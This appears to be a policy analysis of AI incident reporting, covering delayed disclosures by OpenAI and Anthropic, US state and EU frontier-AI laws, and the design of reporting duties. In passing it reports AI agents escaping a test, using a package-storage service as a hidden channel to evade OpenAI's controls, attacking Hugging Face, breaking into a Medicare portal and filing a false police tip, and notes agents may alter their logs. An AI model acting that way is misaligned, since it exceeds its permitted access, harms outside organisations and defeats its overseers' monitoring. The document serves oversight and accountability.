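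The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. That was lucky, because the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They criticised the company for taking roughly two months to detect and report it. Most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip, so a rule requiring it to report within a day of detection would have shortened the police department's 81-day wait by only eight days.

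Anthropic handled notification better than OpenAI had in Australia. It notified each agency involved, briefed the White House, and left the organisations' names out of its public report because some of them had asked it to. But it took nine days to tell the police about a short false statement in a murder case, and it is hard to see what needed investigating for that long before it could call them.

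### Why OpenAI took so long

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the Medicare delay to reporters on 15 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI found the break-in during a review it had begun after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI systems flagging suspicious material for people to examine. Lehane admitted that "we should have been a lot faster and a lot quicker on that."

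The volume of data is a good explanation for the weeks before 12 August, but not for the 29 days that followed, when OpenAI had already singled out this event and written it up. Lehane said that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident it has identified an incident. Either OpenAI needed another month to become confident, or it had not yet adopted that practice.

OpenAI may have spent some of that month checking what the agent had read, since Services Australia would have wanted to know whether patients' records were safe. Lehane said that some governments want to be told only after a deep analysis, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". A developer can satisfy both by sending a short warning first and the analysis later.

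### OpenAI's new deadlines

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode, it wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Misalignment here means behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

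Any OpenAI employee can now flag a possible case. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for the cases:

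- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** OpenAI aims to publish within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** OpenAI sets no fixed timetable. This track is for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify third parties.

The framework improves reporting of incidents that stay inside OpenAI. Before it existed, OpenAI often waited to combine several cases in one report, and it called its disclosures "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The team that saw the message board in May would now have an obvious place to report it.

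It does much less for affected parties, because the deadlines are for publishing a report and cases with outside victims are likely to go on the track that has no deadline. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on that track. The Medicare break-in presumably would have too. If the 12-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

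Publishing these cases more slowly is sensible because a public report could reveal a weakness that the victim has not yet repaired, or name an organisation that would rather stay anonymous. But neither concern justifies delaying private notice to the victim. OpenAI could keep the open-ended timetable for publication and set itself a deadline of a day or two for telling victims privately.

The gap caused confusion in Canberra almost immediately. On 18 September, an employee in the minister's office read about the new deadlines and asked McDonald whether they applied to the Medicare break-in. The government did not know whether OpenAI was about to publish.

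OpenAI presented the framework as a first step towards standards that it said the industry lacked. But The Next Web pointed out that the company had already signed an EU code with deadlines for reporting some serious incidents. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it.

### What the White House demanded

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, in early October. On 9 October, the day Anthropic briefed it on the visa applications, the task force said AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a recurrence. It said "this notification and remediation process is not optional", and officials said the requirements included notifying affected parties.

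PJ Media observed that the statement did not specify any penalty for a company that fails to report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period runs until 12 February 2027. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The White House said that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

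So for now the demand seems to rest on political pressure. That pressure could be considerable, because the task force includes officials responsible for consumer protection and defence technology, and AI companies want to avoid investigations and keep their government contracts. But a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing event cannot look up what counts as "immediately" or what happens if it reports late.

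The day after the meeting, three federal agencies, including NIST, published more detailed guidance, which is voluntary. Hoefer explains that it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving.

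Under this definition, OpenAI could not easily have treated the wiki as only a research finding. The guidance also covers near misses and provides channels for sharing them, along with incidents, with the three agencies. Under the guidance, developers should keep logs that nobody can alter without detection, and they should reconstruct what their agents did and find the root cause.

### Singapore's request and Australia's planned law

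K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened. The request carried no penalty. OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it would not commit to doing so within a set number of days. Lehane said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a timeline.

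The promise depends heavily on the word "confident". A company that wants more time can always run another check, and the Medicare case shows how long checking can take even when the company has no obvious wish to hide anything.

Australia has gone further than either government. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and how OpenAI gave notice, and his department led a rapid review of the break-in. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), they include considering mandatory reporting within a fixed time, which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as hacking by agents.

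The same day, the government announced plans for a law that would require companies developing the most advanced models to notify it of incidents "rapidly", and would create a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. The proposed requirements have no legal force until Parliament passes it.

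How well the law works will depend on several points the government has not yet settled. It has not defined which companies the law covers, what counts as an incident or how many days "rapidly" allows. It also has not decided how far to protect companies that report. A parliamentary committee wanted to limit how regulators can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that supplied it, and the review recommended exploring the idea, but the announcement did not mention it.

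The review also suggested reforming the criminal law, and officials will consider a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the Medicare break-in and that the agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

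OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell anyone.

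## Frontier AI laws: who in a corporate group must report, and what

California and the European Union already required OpenAI and Anthropic to report certain incidents to a government when the two companies told the Australian parliament that they decided for themselves whether to report a break-in. New York and Illinois will have similar laws in force from 1 January 2027. But these laws cover so few kinds of failure that OpenAI could plausibly treat even the attack on Hugging Face as outside them. They also place the duty to report on a single company, regardless of its corporate group.

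### The four laws side by side

California's rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York passed a first version of its RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced the text through the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*. The new wording is in the state's legal code under the headings *Definitions* (2026) and *Reporting* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires reporting, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the deadlines.

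| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The company that trained, or began training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident | Same | Same | A serious incident |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that it happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | When the developer knows enough to reasonably believe it happened | Under the code, when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved |
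| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

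Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties. All three states also set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. California could fine a developer with a turnover of $10 billion at most $1 million for one violation, while the EU could fine it $300 million.

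### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
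- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

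So a near miss is reportable only if it involves deception. If a model escaped its developer's control and nearly killed someone but did not deceive the developer, none of the three states would require a report.

New York's original 2025 bill covered much more. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a developer would have had to report four kinds of event even if nobody was hurt, provided they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The legislature later replaced this definition with California's, so New York's law now differs from California's mainly in its shorter deadline, higher penalty for repeat violations and rules on what officials may do with a report.

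California's whistleblower protections use a slightly broader definition, under which a theft of model weights counts even if it only damages property. The legislature therefore had wording that would have covered purely financial harm, but did not use it for the developer's duty to report.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Property harm has no billion-dollar minimum, so the EU duty covers much smaller events. The Act also has a lower computing threshold, presuming systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. GPT-4 would exceed the EU threshold, although it fell short of California's.

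The code allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. It also allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

### Which company in the group has the duty

The state laws define a frontier developer as a "person" who trained, or began to train, a frontier model. A parent company that only owns the lab has not trained a model, so it has no duty to report, even if its managers know more about the incident than the lab's managers do.

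Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million a year that makes a lab a "large frontier developer". Apart from defining the word "affiliate", the California and New York laws use it only for this test. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones have to publish a safety framework and can be fined by the state for failing to report. A lab with revenue of $40 million has the same 15 days to report as OpenAI, but California has set no penalty for it if it doesn't. If a company with revenue of $2 billion bought the lab, the state could fine it.

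Computing power works differently, which could leave a gap in some groups. California counts both the original training run and later modifications toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, but it also requires that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use" more than that amount. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and its sister company develops it further with another 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but neither company exceeded the threshold on its own. Read literally, California's law would require neither to report. A court might well reject that reading, since it would let a group escape the law by dividing the work.

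New York and Illinois are better protected because both define "person" to include a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert". Two subsidiaries that deliberately trained a model together would probably fit that definition. SB 53 does not define "person".

The EU's AI Act instead requires the provider to report, and defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If one subsidiary trained a model and another sold it in Europe, the first would have to report an incident to California and the second to the AI Office. Each would therefore need to hear about an incident from the other in time to report it.

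### Whose knowledge starts the clock

None of the state laws specifies whether an affiliate's knowledge counts as the developer's. California's reporting period begins when "a frontier developer discovers" the incident. Under the ordinary rule of imputed knowledge, a company is generally treated as knowing what its own engineers discover, but not what a sister company discovers.

Suppose a lab in San Francisco trains a model, and an affiliate in New York uses it to run a warehouse. On 1 March 2027 the model does not carry out a command to stop the machinery, and a worker breaks an arm. This is a loss of control that causes injury, so the lab has to report it. The affiliate tells the lab about the incident three weeks later, on 22 March.

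| | If only the lab's knowledge counts | If the affiliate's knowledge also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Report due in California | 6 April | 16 March |
| Report due in New York | 25 March | 4 March |

In the first column, the lab can meet both deadlines even though the group has known about the injury for weeks. In the second, it has missed both before it learns of the injury. In the Roche case, European drug regulators wanted a rule like the second one, and they at least had guidance that counted the deadline from when a contractor received a report. The state AI laws contain nothing comparable.

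A regulator in New York could argue that a parent and its lab are a "group of persons acting in concert", and therefore one person with combined knowledge. This argument might succeed if the parent helped to run the model. It is less convincing if the parent only owns the lab, because the same law defines affiliates separately, which would hardly be necessary if every corporate group were already one person. A court could also treat an affiliate's knowledge as the lab's if the affiliate was acting on the lab's behalf.

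New York requires developers to report with less certainty. The 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore risks missing the deadline if it keeps investigating until it is sure, as OpenAI seems to have done after the Medicare break-in. However, the law does not specify that the earlier moment governs, so a company might try to rely on the later one. Illinois avoided this problem by using only the reasonable belief test.

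Under a standard of reasonable belief, somebody must still have the facts. If local managers do not recognise that a model has deceived them, or never look at the logs, the developer may have no such belief, and its 72-hour period does not begin.

### Telling the parent, the rivals and the victims

None of the three state laws requires a subsidiary to tell its parent about an incident. California and Illinois require large developers to brief their officers and directors on what employees report through an internal channel, but those directors may sit several levels below the parent's board. New York's Act does not require an internal channel.

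From January 2027, large developers in New York and Illinois must name their parent company in a statement that identifies their main owners, and update the statement when ownership of the model changes. In New York, if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or held one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded parent, the threshold is 50%. The state will therefore know whom to contact if a subsidiary stops responding, although the law doesn't require officials to contact the parent about an incident.

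A group could create its own enforceable reporting duty. In all three states, a large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and how it governs the process internally. It must follow the framework, and the state can fine it if it does not. If a lab's framework said it would tell its parent's safety committee about every critical safety incident within a day, failing to do so would be a violation. But a lab can leave that promise out, and it has some reason to, because the state could fine it for breaking the promise.

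From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent auditor to check each year whether large developers have complied with the framework rules. Neither California nor New York requires an annual audit. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff real authority over them. In doing so, the auditor might find an incident record that never reached the managers responsible for reporting.

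The state laws also do not require developers to warn competitors or the people affected. Under the emergency rule, the police could learn within 24 hours that somebody is in danger, and it would be up to them to tell that person. Competing labs running the same faulty test would have to wait for the government to act or for the developer to tell them voluntarily.

However, each state must accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. An affiliate, a rival, a victim or a testing contractor like Irregular could therefore report without the developer's permission, subject to any contractual promises it had made. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Hugging Face could have filed a public report in July, although for the first few days it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

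### What a report contains and where it can go

The reporting form that each state must provide covers only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain the cause. This partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about rushed reports, since a company can usually describe an event within three days even if it cannot explain it.

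In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that learns more after filing its first report "may" amend it, but does not have to. A developer that honestly omitted something important could therefore leave the report uncorrected. By contrast, NHTSA's rule for Cruise in 2023 made updates compulsory. The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

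In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can fine a provider for supplying incomplete information, according to The Next Web. The Commission published a template for reports in November 2025. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said companies must describe precisely the measures they intend to take.

Developers can submit these reports confidentially to California's cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. New York and Illinois also exempt these reports from disclosure.

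In California, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has nearly the same rule.

New York gives its office more discretion. The office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could presumably include another state or a foreign regulator, and it must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. It may also decide whether to weigh the developer's trade secrets. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents wider access to incident reports as one of the law's advantages over California's.

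Other developers will see very little of what is reported. Each state must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. A rival lab might therefore learn, up to a year late, that some developer had lost control of a model, but probably not how. Because so few developers are above the threshold, officials may also have to remove a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which one it was.

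New York could go further without passing another law. Its office may write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including "sharing plans and protocols" and post-incident information. The office could perhaps use this power to make developers explain whom else they tell.

A developer may eventually be able to comply with the three state laws by following a federal standard instead. Each law allows this if state officials decide that the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent, and a guidance document can qualify. In principle, a state could therefore choose the voluntary guidance that federal agencies published in October 2026, if that guidance met the other conditions. A developer that opted in would then break state law if it failed to follow the guidance. California could stop learning of incidents as a result, because the federal standard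 need not require reports to the state. New York would still receive copies of reports. Illinois will accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

### The Hugging Face attack under the state laws

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, also reports that the attack fell outside California's rules, as did similar breakouts by Anthropic's and Meta's models. New York's and Illinois' laws were not yet in force, but they would have applied the same definition.

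Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out:

| Kind of incident | What matches | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | The agents broke into a company that hosts other developers' models | Any death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control | Anything near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
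| Loss of control | OpenAI did not know for days what its agents had done | Any death or injury |

The state laws apply from the time a developer starts training a model, so it doesn't matter that one of the models was unreleased. The reporting form also includes a question specifically about internal use.

The clause about deception is harder. It requires no injury, but it has several conditions, and OpenAI could contest each of them.

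OpenAI's agents got around its controls by using a package-storage service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Using an ordinary service as a secret channel looks deceptive, but exploiting a flaw doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone. Whether the agents were deceptive would depend largely on whether they tried to conceal their activity from OpenAI or simply used a route that nobody was watching.

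OpenAI could also rely on the exception for tests, but this seems a weak defence. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the evaluation, but it was testing their hacking skills, not whether they would deceive it in this way.

The final condition is that the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. About 700 of 1,200 agents joined an attack on a real company that nobody had asked them to attack. That is reasonable evidence that such a group could do far more damage to a hospital or a bank. But the attack did limited harm, and the law does not specify how much the risk must increase, or from what level.

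LawAI, an AI law research organisation, calls the answer "far from clear" under all three state laws, which seems more accurate than Snow's statement. Snow spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and outside investigators published their detailed accounts of how the agents had worked together, so he may not have had the facts most relevant to deception. His office receives the reports, but a court would not have to accept its reading of the law.

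The answer matters outside California because New York and Illinois copied its definition. If officials in those states follow Snow, a similar attack in 2027 would require no report there either. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

If the attack did qualify, OpenAI probably had until 4 August to report it to California, 15 days after its investigators connected the attack to its agents. Its public announcement on 21 July came before that deadline but was not a report to the state. The deadline may have been earlier, because an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board in late May. If that was already a reportable deception, and the team's knowledge counted as OpenAI's, a report was due in June, a month before the attack.

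California might also have learned something from OpenAI's risk summaries. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. If OpenAI assessed that risk after the attack, it might have had to include that assessment in a summary. Such a summary is no substitute for an incident report, because it could arrive months later and depends on the company having made an assessment.

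OpenAI has since asked California to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### Unreleased models under EU law

In Europe, the harm requirement is less likely to rule out a duty to report the attack. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed it in full. If the code applied, OpenAI's report was due on 25 July, five days after it learned that its agents were involved.

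The models may not have been covered. According to The Next Web, the duties in Article 55 apply once a provider has placed a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal research model it had never released.

OpenAI has a good argument from the Act's wording that an unreleased model is exempt. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that happens. The agents were in a test, so the exclusion would seem to cover a model that had not been released.

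There are two arguments for the opposite view. The first is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI had not meant them to, and an escape from a closed test is hardly a real-world test. The second argument is somewhat stronger and relies on the Act's introductory text, which describes internal use as exempt when a model serves purely internal processes and does not affect people's rights. An attack on another company's servers is hard to describe as purely internal, but the introductory text only helps courts interpret the Act and doesn't create duties.

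The other argument does not depend on the unreleased model. OpenAI attributed the attack to several models, "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model", as quoted by KQED. The contrast suggests that Sol was already on the market. If Sol was available in the EU, OpenAI was its provider and had to report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI might reply that the version in the test had fewer safeguards than the one it sold, or that Sol played only a small part. The second reply may not help, because under the code a provider may have to report even if its model was only indirectly involved.

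The Commission has confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, but the report does not settle this because it concerns the German wiki, not Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that the agents' 18,000 posts on the wiki caused serious harm, so it is doubtful that the episode was a serious incident under the Act or that any of the code's deadlines applied. OpenAI has not explained which obligation it was reporting under, or whether those agents were running on a released model. It may have filed the report as a precaution, without accepting that it had to.

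The Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July in any case, because its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The next attack by an unreleased model will be a better test of whether the duty covers such attacks.

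## What the cases share, and how a reporting duty could be built

A broader law alone might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the staff who restarted the tests in July never learned what an OpenAI team had seen in May. In most of the other cases too, somebody knew about the problem early, but the information did not get far.

| Case | Who knew first | Where the news stopped | Hidden or lost | What exposed it |
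|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | A contractor at the scene, then Cruise's engineers | Before the written reports to NHTSA | Disputed; Cruise admitted filing a false report | The full video; GM then insisted on a corrected report |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft staff | Before OpenAI's directors | Unclear | A director heard informally; a former employee later told the press |
| Danske Bank, 2007–2014 | Branch staff in Tallinn | At branch management, later among executives in Copenhagen | Hidden | A whistleblower's email and a visit by head office's auditors |
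| Roche, until 2012 | Staff of Genentech's insurance programme and its contractors | Before Roche's drug-safety staff | Apparently lost | British inspectors |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | The plant's operators, then engineers at the reactor's maker | Inside the maker and the NRC | Lost | The accident at Three Mile Island |
| Davis-Besse, 2001 | Plant staff who knew the inspections were incomplete | In the operator's statements to the NRC | Hidden | A repair that uncovered the corroded steel |
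| Irregular's test environment, 2026 | Apparently nobody, for months | In test transcripts that nobody had checked | Lost | Anthropic's search, after OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI's message board, 2026 | An internal team | Before the staff who restarted the tests | Apparently lost | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI's security team | At OpenAI for 29 days, then in a public mailbox | Delayed | OpenAI's own email |

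Local managers clearly hid a failure in only two of these nine cases, at Danske's branch and at Davis-Besse in 2001. More often, the people who knew didn't realise who else needed the information, or nobody had the job of passing it on.

In five cases the truth came out when somebody looked at the original evidence instead of a summary. That evidence was Cruise's video, the Danske branch's customer files, Genentech's insurance records, Anthropic's transcripts and the steel at Davis-Besse.

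The table probably makes hiding look rarer than it is, because a failure that managers hid successfully could not appear in it. It also leaves out failures that staff reported promptly and fixed, so it can't show how often reporting works.

### A local manager's choice

A manager who learns of a failure can report it or keep quiet. Reporting usually costs the manager something, such as a delayed release, a smaller bonus or an unpleasant meeting at head office. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless somebody finds out. Hiding therefore pays when

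*C* > *p* × *P*

Here *C* is the cost of reporting, *p* is the chance that somebody discovers the failure anyway, and *P* is the penalty for hiding it.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a manager the equivalent of 10 months' pay, and being caught hiding it would cost 50 months' pay. If the chance of being caught is 0.1, the expected penalty for hiding it is 0.1 × 50 = 5 months' pay, which is less than the cost of reporting. If the chance is 0.3, the expected penalty is 15 months' pay, and reporting costs less. The two options have the same expected cost when the chance is 0.2.

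| Situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Penalty for hiding | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Hide |
| Better detection | 10 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | Report |
| Double penalty | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | Neither |
| Double penalty, fewer records | 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Hide |
| Lighter treatment for reporting | 4 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Report |

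The fourth row describes a real danger. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear their incident reports will be used in a lawsuit. A harsher penalty can then reduce the chance of discovery and leave the manager's incentives unchanged.

The penalty also has to fall on the person who decides whether to report. In the Danske case it fell on the bank, years later, whereas the managers in Tallinn would have lost their most profitable business at once if they had reported honestly. A fine on the company influences a local manager only if the parent company makes that manager bear some of the consequences.

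The manager also leaves everyone else's interests out of the calculation. If three other labs in the group run the same faulty test, a report might save each of them from an accident, but the manager who files it gets none of that benefit. This is the main reason for a parent company to impose a duty instead of relying on managers' judgement.

The inequality is only a rough guide. People often report even when staying silent would serve them better, as Danske's whistleblower did, and few managers know how likely discovery is. It also assumes that the manager knows about the failure, which was not true at Roche. A reporting duty therefore has to make hiding a failure worse for the manager than reporting it, and include a way to find failures that nobody has noticed.

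### The parts of a duty

**Trigger.** Staying silent carries no penalty unless a rule defines what people have to report. The voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 offers wording that an engineer could apply without consulting a lawyer. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Its examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and misuse of physical machinery.

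In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder criticises the guidance for excluding actions that an outsider tricked an agent into taking. He sells security products, but he has a point, because a company needs to know when an agent has copied its records, whoever caused it. A group could drop the exclusion from its own rule. It will need to revise whatever trigger it chooses as the technology changes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that policymakers be able to change what a threshold is based on, as well as its numerical value.

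**Deadline.** Without a deadline, a manager can always claim to be still investigating, as the maker of Davis-Besse's reactor was for 13 months. The first report should be short enough to write before anyone knows the cause. American federal agencies already report cyberattacks this way. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes guidelines that give them one hour to notify the government's cybersecurity agency and leave the search for the root cause to the end of the process.

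A reporting deadline would not have helped Anthropic notice its model's false police tip sooner. A group could also limit how long test logs may go unchecked, for example to one week. Automated monitors could do most of the checking, while people read whatever the monitors flag and a random sample of the rest.

**Imputed knowledge.** If the reporting deadline runs from when any affiliate or contractor learns of an incident, as European drug regulators wanted in the Roche case, a parent company has a reason to get better at discovering incidents in its subsidiaries. But a parent that learns of an incident after the deadline would have to admit a violation to report it, and might prefer to keep quiet. The group's policy or the law could solve this by waiving the parent's penalty if it reports within a few days of actually finding out, while still penalising the subsidiary that withheld the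 information.

**Independent channel.** Suppose five people at a lab know about a failure, and each has a 2% chance of telling someone outside the local manager's control. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.1. If a trusted channel raises each person's chance to 7%, the combined chance rises to 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 0.3. That is enough to change the manager's choice in the example, even though each employee still has a 93% chance of staying silent. The calculation assumes the five decide independently, but colleagues who share an office and a boss may all keep quiet together, so the real gain could be smaller.

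**Audits of raw logs.** An audit that catches one in nine hidden failures would raise the chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.2, the manager's break-even point. The auditors should choose which logs to read and should come from outside the lab, whereas most of those who audited Danske's branch came from inside the bank.

An AI agent may be able to alter its logs, a problem that bank records do not have. TechRadar's contributor recommends relying on the logs of the system the agent acted on, and treating the agent's own account as a claim that needs checking. The lab must also keep the logs, because investigators may be unable to recreate a failure without the original record. Participants at a NIST workshop in May pointed out that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

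**Early reports should be treated more lightly.** In the last row of the table, reporting costs a manager 4 months' pay instead of 10, and the manager reports even when the chance of discovery is only 0.1. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them, though what physicians say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do. The lighter treatment should apply only to managers who report before anyone else finds the failure. Otherwise, they could hide it, wait to see whether an auditor noticed, and still be treated lightly.

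**Feedback.** Employees stop reporting if nothing seems to happen. Wei and Heim note that some American railway companies withdrew from their industry's voluntary reporting system because they thought it was ineffective, whereas the aviation system it was modelled on regularly issues warnings based on the reports it receives. A parent company could extend SB 53's monthly updates to everyone who reports, and tell them what it changed or why it changed nothing.

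### Near misses and mandates

The main proposals for AI incident reporting share the premise that governments need better information, but they differ on how much of it companies should have to supply. In their study of SB 53, Singer and colleagues say California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

GovAI, an AI policy think tank, wants a considerably broader duty. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends that policymakers:

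1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage candid, early reports by trying out safe harbours;
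7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the industry learns the lessons.

These recommendations fit the 2026 cases well. For example, Hugging Face might have identified its attacker sooner with better tracing. GovAI also points out that existing laws did not bring the recent incidents to light. The public learned of them from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that agents had breached.

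GovAI's claim that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack is doubtful, because the incident report confirmed by the European Commission is about the German wiki. GovAI may mean a less formal notice, or it may have confused the two incidents.

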